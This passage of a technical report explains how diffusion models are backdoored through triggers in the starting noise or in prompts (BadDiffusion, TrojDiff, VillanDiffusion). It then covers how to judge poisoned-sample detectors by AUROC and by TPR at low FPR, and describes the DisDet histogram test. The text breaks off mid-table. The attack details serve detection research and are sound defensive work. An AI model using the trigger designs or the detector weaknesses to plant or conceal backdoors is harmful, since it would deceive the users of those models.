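# Detecting poisoned samples in diffusion models by distribution discrepancy, and reading AUROC and true-positive rates at low false-positive rates

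## How a diffusion model is backdoored and what a detector must decide

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model. The model produces ordinary images unless its input contains the trigger, a particular pattern or phrase, in which case it produces what the attacker chose. The detectors described here examine one sample at a time, either an input to the model or an image in its training set, and flag any whose statistics differ too much from those of clean samples.

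Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, trace the risk to two common practices. Developers train on large datasets from open sources, which may already contain poisoned data, and they publish finished models on platforms such as Hugging Face, where attackers can also publish models.

### From noise to image

Most of the attacks target a design that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, usually shortened to DDPM. It has a forward process that destroys images and a reverse process that makes them. The forward process needs no learning. It takes a training image x_0, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and mixes in a little Gaussian noise at each of T = 1,000 steps. The noisy image after any number of steps t has a simple form:

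x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ε comes from N(0, I).

N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian distribution, in which every value in the array is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. On the schedule Ho and colleagues used, less than one per cent of the image's amplitude remains at step 1,000, so x_T is practically pure noise.

Training picks an image, a step t and a noise array ε at random, builds x_t from the formula, and adjusts the network to recover ε from x_t and t. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

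Generation runs in the other direction. The sampler draws x_T from N(0, I), the network estimates the noise in it, and the sampler subtracts a scaled part of that estimate and adds a small amount of fresh noise. It repeats this from step 1,000 down to step 1, leaving out the fresh noise at the last step. Broad shapes appear early and details late. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this progression as the central idea of the whole family. A later sampler, DDIM, skips most of the steps and can also omit the fresh noise, so that the starting noise alone determines the finished image. If a model takes no prompt, its only input is an array of random numbers (3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image), so a trigger has to be in that array.

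A text-to-image diffusion model takes a prompt as input in addition to the noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller array, the latent, where all the noising and denoising happens. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, and cross-attention layers in the denoising network feed those vectors into the noise estimate at every step. *A-STAR* (2023), which presents a text-to-image method built on this design, describes generation as encoding the prompt, drawing a latent from a Gaussian, denoising it for T steps, and decoding the result into pixels. An attacker can therefore put a trigger in the noise or in the prompt.

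### Two behaviours in one model

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) gives the attacker two goals, utility and specificity. High utility means that clean inputs still yield images as good as those of an untampered model, and high specificity means that inputs with the trigger reliably yield the target.

When the trigger is in the noise, whether the model produces a normal image or the target depends only on the distribution the starting array is drawn from. In *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), noise from N(0, I) gives normal images and noise from N(μ, γ²I) gives the target. Here μ = (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the trigger image and γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a poisoned input is the blend (1 − γ)δ + γε, with ε drawn from N(0, I). Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture as δ and set γ to 0.6. Each value in the poisoned array then has a mean of 0.4 times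 the matching trigger pixel and a variance of 0.36, compared with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for clean noise. Anyone who has the array can compute both quantities. The paper also tried a patch trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner, which changes the noise only inside the square.

Chen and colleagues found that the attack weakens when the blended noise overlaps too much with clean noise, which they attribute to the model's difficulty in separating the two during training. This helps a defender slightly, because a working trigger of this kind has to leave some regularity in the input, although a given test may not measure that regularity.

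Three published attacks on the noise input recur throughout the detection literature:

- BadDiffusion, the attack in Chou, Chen and Ho's 2022 paper, adds the trigger to noise of unchanged variance in a DDPM and leaves the sampler as it was.
- TrojDiff blends the trigger into the noise, which also shrinks the variance, and covers both DDPM and DDIM, with a modified sampler for the poisoned inputs.
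- VillanDiffusion, from Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, extends BadDiffusion to further model types and to many off-the-shelf samplers, and allows a caption to serve as the trigger.

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *TERD* that a single expression covers all three: x_t = a·x_0 + b·ε + c·r, where x_0 is the target image, r is the trigger, and c rises from 0 at the finished image to 1 at full noise. A defender can work out a and b from the ordinary diffusion process. The attacker chooses how c rises between those endpoints and keeps the trigger and target secret.

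The attacks also differ in what they make the model generate. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion target one fixed image. In one BadDiffusion experiment, a face generator produced the same image of a cat whenever its starting noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. The usual measure of success for a fixed target is the mean squared error between the output and the target image. TrojDiff can target either a fixed image or a whole class, in which case each poisoned input produces a different member of the class. The class can be one the model already generates, such as horses for a model trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten categories), or a new one, such as handwritten eights.

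When the attack targets a class, the attack success rate is the share of outputs that a separate classifier assigns to that class. With the blended trigger on a CIFAR-10 DDPM, Chen and colleagues measured 90.1% for horses and 99.3% for eights. Some of the apparent failures for horses are probably classifier errors, because the classifier correctly classified only 90.0% of genuine horse photographs from the test set.

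A defender has reason for suspicion when a fixed image appears a second time, but another horse from a model that normally generates horses is not evidence of a backdoor. In that case, it is better to inspect the input than the output.

Ordinary quality checks are also of little use for detecting a backdoor. People who download an image model commonly compute its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they match better. On CIFAR-10, TrojDiff raised the average FID of a DDPM by at most 0.20, from a baseline of 4.60. BadDiffusion sometimes improved FID. A model of celebrity faces fine-tuned with half its training samples poisoned scored about 10% better than the clean original. Chou and colleagues found that poisoning only 5% of the samples was enough to implant the backdoor in most of their CIFAR-10 settings.

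They also found by accident that a simple change to sampling disabled the backdoor. Clipping the model's running estimate of the finished image to the range −1 to 1 at every step did this and left clean images about as good as before. A year later, Chou and colleagues reported in VillanDiffusion that clipping is less effective when the attack is used on other models and samplers. Since defenders can't rely on neutralising every trigger, they have reason to look for the samples that contain one.

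### Inputs, training images and whole models

A defender can test the input at generation time, the images in the training set, or the model as a whole. This report covers detectors of the first two kinds. It discusses whole-model tests, which return a single verdict on a set of weights, only where an input detector borrows from them.

A *poisoned input* is noise or a prompt that carries the trigger when someone generates an image. A *poisoned training image* is an image, usually with a caption, that an attacker placed in the training set to plant the backdoor. An input detector checks inputs to a model already in use, and each detection prevents one bad output. A training-set detector checks the data before the model is trained and may prevent the backdoor itself, if the defender has the data.

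Often the defender cannot see the training data. In BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over only the finished weights, so the victim can examine only those weights and the incoming noise. Other attacks leave evidence in the data. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor methods for diffusion models, includes one that only attaches a target prompt of the form "A photo of a [class name]" to the wrong training images. The person who trains on that data can be honest. Chou and colleagues wrote in the VillanDiffusion paper that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models, arguing that these models learn the gradient of the data distribution and not the distribution itself. An attack that works through labels alone is hard to reconcile with such a general claim, and it is the reason for having training-set detectors.

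### Who controls what

In the noise attacks, as in other supply-chain attacks, the attacker trains or fine-tunes a model, publishes it, and waits for someone to adopt it. The user may check its quality and may even hold some of the clean training data, as the VillanDiffusion paper assumes. A more unusual assumption is that someone supplies starting noise containing the trigger when the model is used. A standard sampler draws that noise itself, so an outsider can't insert the trigger through a hosted service that works this way.

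Sui, Phan and colleagues (2025) adopt this threat model in *DisDet*, the journal version of a paper on detecting poisoned noise, but concede that it "might currently seem impractical". They defend it as a way to study the basic properties of backdoors in diffusion models. A trigger can enter more naturally in tasks that start from an image. When Chou and colleagues applied BadDiffusion to inpainting, the repair of damaged images, the model produced the target whenever the damaged image contained the trigger, and users of inpainting tools routinely supply damaged images. Still, even a noise detector with perfect scores protects against a threat that few deployed systems face in that form.

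Prompt triggers are much easier for the attacker to use. The attacker still has to tamper with the model or its training data beforehand, but afterwards anyone who can enter a prompt can activate the backdoor, including a user who types the trigger word by chance.

Mo and colleagues nonetheless set aside prompt attacks and training-set poisoning, saying that defenders can easily handle them by purifying the text encoder or using human inspection. That may be right for some attacks. RickRolling the Artist, an early text-to-image attack, changes only the text encoder, so a clean encoder should remove it. However, VillanDiffusion plants a caption trigger in the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged, and EvilEdit, another attack in the *BackdoorDM* benchmark, edits the model directly. A clean text encoder would not obviously help against either.

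### The decision

What a detector can measure depends on the defender's access to the model. With *black-box* access, the defender can only submit inputs and collect outputs. With *white-box* access, the defender can also read the weights and the values the network computes while generating an image. Neither kind of access reveals the trigger or the target. A test of the starting noise can work with less access than either, because it needs only the incoming array and some clean Gaussian noise for comparison.

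Whatever the access, the detector computes a *detection score* for the sample, a number that should be higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones. It flags the sample if the score reaches a *threshold*, which the defender usually sets using a reference set of samples known to be clean. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Some papers, including *TERD*, report the true-negative rate instead, which is one minus the FPR. Lowering the threshold can raise the TPR and the FPR but never reduces either. AUROC is a common score that summarizes this trade-off over all possible thresholds in one number.

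The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of poisoned inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, measured on the backdoored model without a detector. Suppose that 1,000 poisoned inputs are sent to a model with an ASR of 90%, and that a detector with a TPR of 95% screens them first. The detector misses 50. Those 50 might all produce the attacker's output, or they might all be among the 100 inputs whose trigger would have failed anyway. A defender can't determine from the ASR and TPR alone how many of the missed inputs will succeed.

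## How to read AUROC and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

Two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC but behave very differently at the threshold a defender would choose. An artificial example shows why, and every number in it can be calculated from the Gaussian distribution.

Suppose a diffusion model starts from 3,072 random values, and clean noise comes from N(0, I). Suppose also that the trigger adds 0.05 to every value and leaves the variance at 1. This trigger is far fainter than TrojDiff's blended trigger, and a model might not respond to it, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

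### From two score distributions to a curve

Nobody could notice the shift in a single value, since 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation, but the shifts add up. The sum of all 3,072 values averages 0 for clean noise and 153.6 for poisoned noise, and in both cases its standard deviation is √3072, or about 55.4. Dividing the sum by 55.4 gives a detection score s:

- clean noise: s ~ N(0, 1)
- poisoned noise: s ~ N(d, 1), where d = 0.05 · √3072 = 2.77

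The number d is the length of the shift in the 3,072-dimensional space, measured in standard deviations. No other test can beat this score on this trigger. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the highest TPR at any given FPR comes from thresholding the ratio of the sample's likelihood under the poisoned distribution to its likelihood under the clean one, and here that ratio always rises with the sum. A real defender does not know that the trigger is a uniform shift, so a practical detector could at best match the figures that follow.

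The two bell curves overlap, and any threshold τ in the overlap produces both kinds of error. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. Then

FPR = 1 − Φ(τ) and TPR = Φ(d − τ).

A threshold of 1.39, halfway between the two means, gives an FPR of 8% and a TPR of 92%. Raising it to 2.33 cuts the FPR to 1% and the TPR to 67%. At 3.09 the FPR is 0.1%, and the detector catches only 37% of poisoned inputs.

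The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the detector flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners. A perfect detector's curve passes through the top left corner.

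### AUROC as a ranking probability

AUROC is the area under this curve, or equivalently the average TPR when every FPR from 0 to 1 counts equally:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(u) du, where u is the FPR.

AUROC, the average TPR over all FPRs, is also the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one. If the threshold is set at the score of a random clean sample, the TPR is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than that clean sample. The FPR is the share of clean samples that score above the threshold, and because the threshold comes from a random clean sample, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaging the TPR over random clean samples is therefore the same as averaging it over all FPRs.

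In the example, the difference between a poisoned score and a clean score has mean d and variance 2. The chance that it is positive is Φ(d/√2) = Φ(1.96), so the best possible test has an AUROC of 0.975. This test misses a third of poisoned inputs at 1% FPR and nearly two thirds at 0.1%, even though many readers would consider its AUROC excellent.

The discrepancy arises because AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would deploy. More than half of the 0.975 comes from thresholds at which the detector flags over 50% of clean inputs. Thresholds with an FPR below 1% contribute about 0.005, so a detector that had the same curve above 1% FPR but caught no poisoned inputs below it would still score 0.970.

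McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUROC also equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen poisoned sample. In the example, that average is 2.5%, although the median is 0.28%. Most of the difference comes from a minority of poisoned samples with low scores. To catch any of the lowest-scoring 5%, the defender would have to flag at least 13% of clean noise.

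McDermott and colleagues also found that when a detector corrects one mistake, meaning a clean sample ranked immediately above a poisoned one, AUROC improves by the same amount wherever in the ranking the mistake occurs. For a defender with a strict threshold, mistakes near the top matter most because clean samples ranked there cause the false alarms. Correcting a mistake near the bottom raises AUROC but doesn't change which samples are flagged.

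### Where the low-FPR convention comes from

Reporting the TPR at a fixed, low FPR avoids AUROC's averaging over all FPRs. Machine-learning researchers debated this practice most explicitly in work on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Rezaei and Liu (2020) complained in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that papers in the field reported accuracy, precision and recall for members but left out how often the attacks mistook non-members for members. These false positives were frequent, and most candidate examples in reality are non-members, so the attacks were much less practical than they looked.

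Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned the complaint into a rule for evaluation. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and applied a simple attack, which guesses that an example was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But only 48% of the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which should have been the likeliest members, were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack was therefore good at recognising non-members but could not confidently identify members. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%.

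Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, everything below 1% FPR falls in the leftmost 1% of the plot. They noted that designing for low FPRs was already typical in many areas of computer security.

Their reasoning applies only partly to backdoor detection. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious privacy breach and the second is practically worthless. A backdoor detector that was certain about 0.1% of poisoned inputs and guessed about the rest would be nearly worthless, because each poisoned input it missed could produce the attacker's image. A defender against backdoors therefore needs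 a high TPR at a very low FPR, whereas in membership inference any non-zero TPR there is already a privacy problem.

Papers still follow this convention, often at higher FPRs. *Weak Ties, Strong Signals* (2026), on detecting the training data of diffusion models that generate text, reports AUROC and the TPR at 10% and 1% FPR. Whether an FPR of 1% is low depends on how many clean samples the detector examines.

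### How many alarms are real

Suppose one query in 10,000 carries the trigger from the example. A million queries then include 100 poisoned and 999,900 clean ones. The table shows how the best possible test would perform on them. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine.

| FPR | Threshold | TPR | Poisoned inputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 93% | 93 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
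| 1% | 2.33 | 67% | 67 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 37% | 37 | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 17% | 17 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 7% | 7 | 10 | 40% |

At the 1% setting, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) applies to rare events of any kind, is

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR),

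where p is the share of all samples that are poisoned. When p is very small, nearly all the weight in the denominator falls on the FPR.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

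His main example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. In this setting, the FPR affects that share far more than the TPR does. Cutting the TPR from 100% to 70% would lower the share only to 58%, whereas raising the FPR to 0.1% would lower it to about 2%.

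Axelsson also considered how many false alarms the person responding would tolerate. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships led him to think that most would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. To get false alarms down even to half of all alarms in the Gaussian example, the defender would have to set the FPR to about five in a million, and the detector would then catch 5% of the poisoned inputs.

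How much this matters depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If a service draws its own starting noise, it can discard a flagged array and draw another without users noticing. An FPR of 10% might be acceptable there, and in the example it would come with a TPR of 93%. A false alarm on a prompt is more harmful, because the service has to refuse a legitimate request or ask someone to review it. A false alarm on a damaged photograph that a user has submitted for repair is also more harmful, because the service can't replace the photograph with a random one. In a training-set detector, false alarms remove some clean images, and the share of poisoned samples may also be much higher than in a stream of queries.

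### The dispute over class imbalance

When positives are rare, people often replace AUROC with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for TPR. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulated classifiers to argue for this change when the classes are unequal in size. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the usual reason, which is that the FPR divides false alarms by the number of negatives, so it can stay low even when there are many false alarms.

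McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for its origin and found that authors often made it without a citation or cited papers that contain no argument for it. They argue mathematically that AUPRC differs from AUROC mainly in giving more weight to mistakes at high scores. Whether that weighting suits a particular application can't be decided from the rarity of positives alone.

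In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers on 10,000 samples. They varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99 while keeping the score distributions fixed. AUROC stayed the same, but AUPRC changed drastically. At one point on the ROC curve, with the same TPR and FPR, precision fell from 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 to 0.39 at 1:99 because a larger share of the samples were negative.

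The critics of AUPRC are right that rarity does not inflate AUROC. The Gaussian example has an AUROC of 0.975 whether half of the inputs are poisoned or one in 10,000. But because AUROC does not depend on how common poisoned inputs are, nobody can infer from it what share of the flagged inputs are false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason in an application that has to limit the proportion of false detections.

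AUPRC does not automatically solve the problem either. If it is calculated on a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, the precision figures are for a setting in which half of all queries are attacks. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early abnormal growth in the oesophagus, concludes that neither AUROC nor AUPRC alone reflects the operational burden of false alarms. A defender can estimate that burden better by combining the TPR and FPR at the intended threshold with several plausible values of p.

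Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise, the partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve below a chosen FPR. In their simulations, it distinguished two classifiers that had the same full AUROC, one of which was much better at low FPRs. They set the limit at an FPR of 10%, which would allow 100,000 false alarms per million clean queries. With a limit of 1%, the average TPR in the Gaussian example is 54%, compared with a full AUROC of 0.975.

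### Accuracy, F1 and the FPR at 100% TPR

Detection papers also report scores computed at a single threshold, such as accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs, the best threshold in the example is midway between the two means and gives an accuracy of 92%. With one poisoned input in 10,000, the accuracy at that threshold is still 92%, but a detector that never flags anything achieves 99.99%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate, is only 50% for that detector. However, an FPR of 8% lowers balanced accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, even though it means about 83,000 false alarms per million queries.

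The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR), so, like precision, it depends on the share of poisoned samples in the test set. At the 1% FPR setting, the example has an F1 of 0.80 on a balanced test set and 0.013 on the stream with one poisoned query in 10,000. Readers can compare F1 or precision between papers only if the test sets contain the same share of poisoned samples. Even within one paper, precision can differ between detectors with similar AUROC, as in the results for UFID, a detector that perturbs its input. It also helps to check which class a paper calls positive, particularly for *TERD*.

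Some authors fix the TPR at 100% and report the resulting FPR. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* for CASCADE, their detector of poisoned image–caption pairs. CASCADE protects CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions rather than generate images, but the evaluation problem is the same. They also tested CLIPScore, an existing detector that flags a pair when the image and caption are too dissimilar. Its AUROC against the BadNets attack was 0.9964, but catching every poisoned pair meant flagging 34.11% of clean ones. At their poisoning rate of 0.5%, CLIPScore would remove about 339,000 clean pairs from a dataset of a million. CASCADE's FPR averaged 5.79% over nine attacks, which would remove about 58,000 clean pairs from the same dataset.

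This score is strict, but it depends entirely on the lowest-scoring poisoned sample in the test set, and therefore on the number of samples tested. In the Gaussian example, the lowest of 100 poisoned scores would be about 0.26 on average, and a threshold there flags 40% of clean noise. The lowest of 1,000 would be about −0.47, which raises the FPR to 68% for the same detector. With enough test samples, the FPR would approach 100%.

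The two numbers also constrain each other. If a detector reaches a TPR of 100% at an FPR of f, its ROC curve runs along the top of the plot from f onwards, so its AUROC must be at least 1 − f. For DAO, another detector, Chen, Li and colleagues list an FPR of 2.06% at a TPR of 100% against BadNets, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but they list 0.9527. Against the Blended attack, they list an FPR of 3.33%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.967, but they list 0.8450. In each case, the FPR and AUROC can't both describe the same set of scores. They may come from different runs, or one may be a mistake.

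### How many test samples a claim needs

A low FPR is hard to measure because false alarms are rare. A detector that raises none on 500 clean samples may still have a true FPR above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean samples is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n when f is small. With 500 samples the limit is about 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms in a million clean queries. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean samples with no false alarms.

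The TPR has its own margin of error. If a detector catches 67 of 100 poisoned inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 75%. If it catches 670 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 64% to 70%. A difference of two or three points between detectors tested on a few hundred samples may therefore be due to chance, unless a paired analysis on the same samples shows otherwise.

These intervals are calculated as if the threshold were known, but researchers usually have to estimate it too. Suppose they choose the threshold that 5 of 500 clean samples exceed and report the result as "TPR at 1% FPR". The true FPR at that threshold could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. In the Gaussian example, the TPR ranges from 52% to 78% over that interval, so the 500 clean samples contribute more uncertainty than the 100 poisoned ones. A claim about an FPR of 0.1% is even harder to support with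 500 clean samples, because a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.2%.

Testing a detector on the same samples used to set its threshold makes the result look better than it is. If a researcher puts the threshold just above the highest of 500 clean scores, the measured FPR on those 500 is zero by construction. A new clean sample has a 1 in 501 chance of scoring higher than all of them, which means about 2,000 false alarms in a million clean queries. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test set is worse, because it also uses the labels of the poisoned samples, which a defender facing an unknown trigger doesn't have. The reference set used to set the threshold should be separate from the clean and poisoned samples used to measure performance.

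Conformal prediction uses a reference set of clean samples to control the FPR. As Chen, Li and colleagues describe it, the defender computes a p-value by counting how many of the l reference samples score at least as high as the new one, adding one, and dividing by l + 1. Flagging the new sample when its p-value is at most ε keeps the FPR at or below ε. This guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets, and it assumes that new clean samples come from the same source as the reference samples. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(l + 1), so at ε = 0.1% the rule cannot flag anything with 500 reference samples and needs at least 999. CASCADE instead uses suspected poisoned pairs as its reference set, which limits the share of poisoned pairs it mistakes for clean ones.

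A computer can easily draw a million clean starting-noise arrays from N(0, I), score them and locate the threshold for a 0.1% FPR precisely. There is therefore little reason to estimate a noise detector's FPR from a few hundred samples, unless each score requires a compute-heavy run of the diffusion model. Clean prompts, however, have no known distribution, and users change what they ask for, so a threshold that gave a 1% FPR on last year's prompts may give 3% on this year's.

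### From missed inputs to harmful images

The defender ultimately cares how many of the attacker's images get through. If detection and trigger success are independent, the two are related by

ASR after filtering = ASR × (1 − TPR).

With an ASR of 90% and the example's TPR of 67%, about 30% of poisoned inputs escape detection and produce the attacker's image, assuming that detection is independent of whether the trigger works. Without that assumption, the share can be anywhere from 23% to 33%. The detector misses 33% of poisoned inputs, and the trigger fails on 10% of all poisoned inputs, so the share is lowest if all those failures are among the missed inputs and highest if none are.

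For noise triggers, the result may be lower than the independent estimate, because the overlap with clean noise that weakens TrojDiff also makes detection harder. The inputs that a detector misses might therefore be the ones least likely to work. But Chen, Song and Li's finding concerns different trigger settings, and individual inputs with the same trigger may not follow the pattern. An experimenter can find out by running the missed inputs through the model and counting the attacker's images.

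The multiplication applies only to input detectors. When a training-set detector misses some poisoned images, the model trains on them, and even a few may be enough to plant the backdoor. Removing 90% of the poisoned images might not reduce the ASR by 90%, so the only reliable test is to train a model on the filtered data and measure its ASR.

An attacker can also try more than once. If the detector has a TPR of 90%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts escapes detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If each undetected attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten produces the attacker's image is 61%. At the example's TPR of 67%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts escapes detection is 98%.

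Attempts are independent only if something relevant changes between them. A detector that involves no randomness gives an identical array the same score each time. If the same trigger is added to fresh noise, the score varies as it does in the example. A prompt detector might miss one trigger phrase on every attempt and catch another every time, so a TPR averaged over the two phrases would not be the detection rate for either.

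Repetition also gives the defender more evidence if queries can be traced to an account. An attacker who makes ten attempts at the 1% FPR setting would set off at least five alarms about 93% of the time. Among honest users who each make 100 independent requests, 63% would set off at least one alarm, but only 0.3% would set off five or more. Suspending accounts after five alarms would therefore stop most persistent attackers and affect few honest users, although an attacker may well obtain a harmful image before the fifth alarm.

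### Averages over attacks

Papers often summarise a defence by its average over several attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Chen, Li and colleagues filtered training data using only the first stage of CASCADE, then measured the ASR of models trained on the filtered data. The average over nine attacks was 14.00%, compared with 80.37% without a defence. The ASR was zero on seven of the attacks, but it was 36.72% on LC and 89.27% on BadCLIP, compared with 98.85% for BadCLIP without a defence. The full version of CASCADE reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 0.26%.

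An average AUROC can also hide poor performance on one attack. CLIPScore averaged 0.9614 over the nine attacks but scored only 0.7864 on LC. Adding more attacks of a kind that a detector already handles well would raise its average without improving its performance on the one it misses. The result for the worst attack is more informative if it is based on enough samples to be reliable, but it still covers only the attacks tested.

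## Testing whether the input noise looks Gaussian

One way to screen starting noise is to test whether it still looks like draws from a standard Gaussian. DisDet (Sui et al., preprint 2024, journal version June 2025) does this with a histogram.

### The PDD score and its threshold

The detector first pools all the values in the array, regardless of their positions. It sorts them into 50 bins and divides each bin's count by the total, so that the bins hold shares adding up to 1. It does the same with clean Gaussian noise to get a reference histogram, which Sui and colleagues call the anchor. The Poisoned Distribution Discrepancy (PDD) score is the KL divergence between the two histograms:

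D = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the share of the input's values in bin i and q_i is the share of the anchor's values there. If a bin holds 8% of the input's values but only 6% of the anchor's, it adds 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.06) = 0.023 to the score. A bin with 1% of the input's values and 2% of the anchor's subtracts 0.007. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two histograms are identical.

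To set the threshold, the defender computes the score for many clean arrays and takes their mean plus three standard deviations. On noise for CIFAR-10 models, clean scores had a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.012. On noise for models of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces used here at 64 × 64 pixels, the figures were 0.007 and 0.003. The thresholds are therefore

- CIFAR-10: 0.031 + 3 × 0.012 = 0.067
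- CelebA: 0.007 + 3 × 0.003 = 0.016

Truong and colleagues describe the rule in their survey as the mean plus three times the variance, but the formula in the DisDet paper uses the standard deviation. The variance of the clean CIFAR-10 scores is only 0.000144, so the survey's version would put the threshold at 0.0314 and flag nearly half of all clean noise.

### Why clean noise scores above zero

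Two clean arrays never have quite the same histogram, because each contains a finite number of random draws. Sui and colleagues call the resulting gap the "base difference" and measure it empirically. A short calculation shows how it depends on the size of the array.

When two histograms are close, the KL divergence is approximately

D ≈ ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)² / q_i.

Suppose first that q_i is the exact Gaussian probability of bin i. For an array of n clean values, the share p_i varies around q_i with variance q_i(1 − q_i)/n. Each bin then adds (1 − q_i)/2n to the expected score, and with B bins the total is

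expected clean score ≈ (B − 1) / 2n.

If the anchor is a single array of n values, its random variation doubles the result to (B − 1)/n. With 50 bins, that gives 0.016 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 array and 0.004 for the 12,288 values of a CelebA array. The standard deviation of the clean score is also inversely proportional to n. A 64 × 64 CelebA image has four times as many values as a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, so both the floor and the threshold should fall about fourfold. The reported mean falls from 0.031 to 0.007, the standard deviation from 0.012 to 0.003, and the threshold from 0.067 to 0.016.

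The reported means are still about twice as high as the formula predicts, and a likely reason is that some bins hold few or no values. If the 50 bins run from −4 to 4, the dozen or so beyond ±3 hold about eight values in total in a clean CIFAR-10 array, and many are empty. When the input has a value in a bin that is empty in the anchor, the KL divergence is infinite unless the program adds a small constant to the empty bin. With a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, each such value raises the score by about 0.005, so three would account for the difference. Sui and colleagues don't say how they handled empty bins, so anyone who rebuilds the detector should recompute the thresholds rather than copy 0.067 and 0.016.

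A defender could also avoid much of this noise by computing the anchor's shares from the Gaussian formula, which is known exactly, instead of estimating them from a sample. No bin would then be empty, and the expected clean score on CIFAR-10 would fall to about 0.008.

Unlike the clean floor, a trigger's contribution to the score does not shrink as the array grows, so larger arrays should make the detector more sensitive. The text-to-image model FLUX starts from 65,536 values, and scaling the CIFAR-10 figure by array size would give it a clean floor of about 0.0015. However, Sui and colleagues tested only models that take no prompt and left models such as Stable Diffusion to future work.

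### Results on fixed triggers

The main tests used the Hello Kitty picture from Chen and colleagues' TrojDiff and the eyeglasses from Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion as triggers. Neither trigger was designed to evade this kind of test.

| Dataset | Noise | PDD score (mean ± standard deviation) | Threshold | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.1–0.2% |
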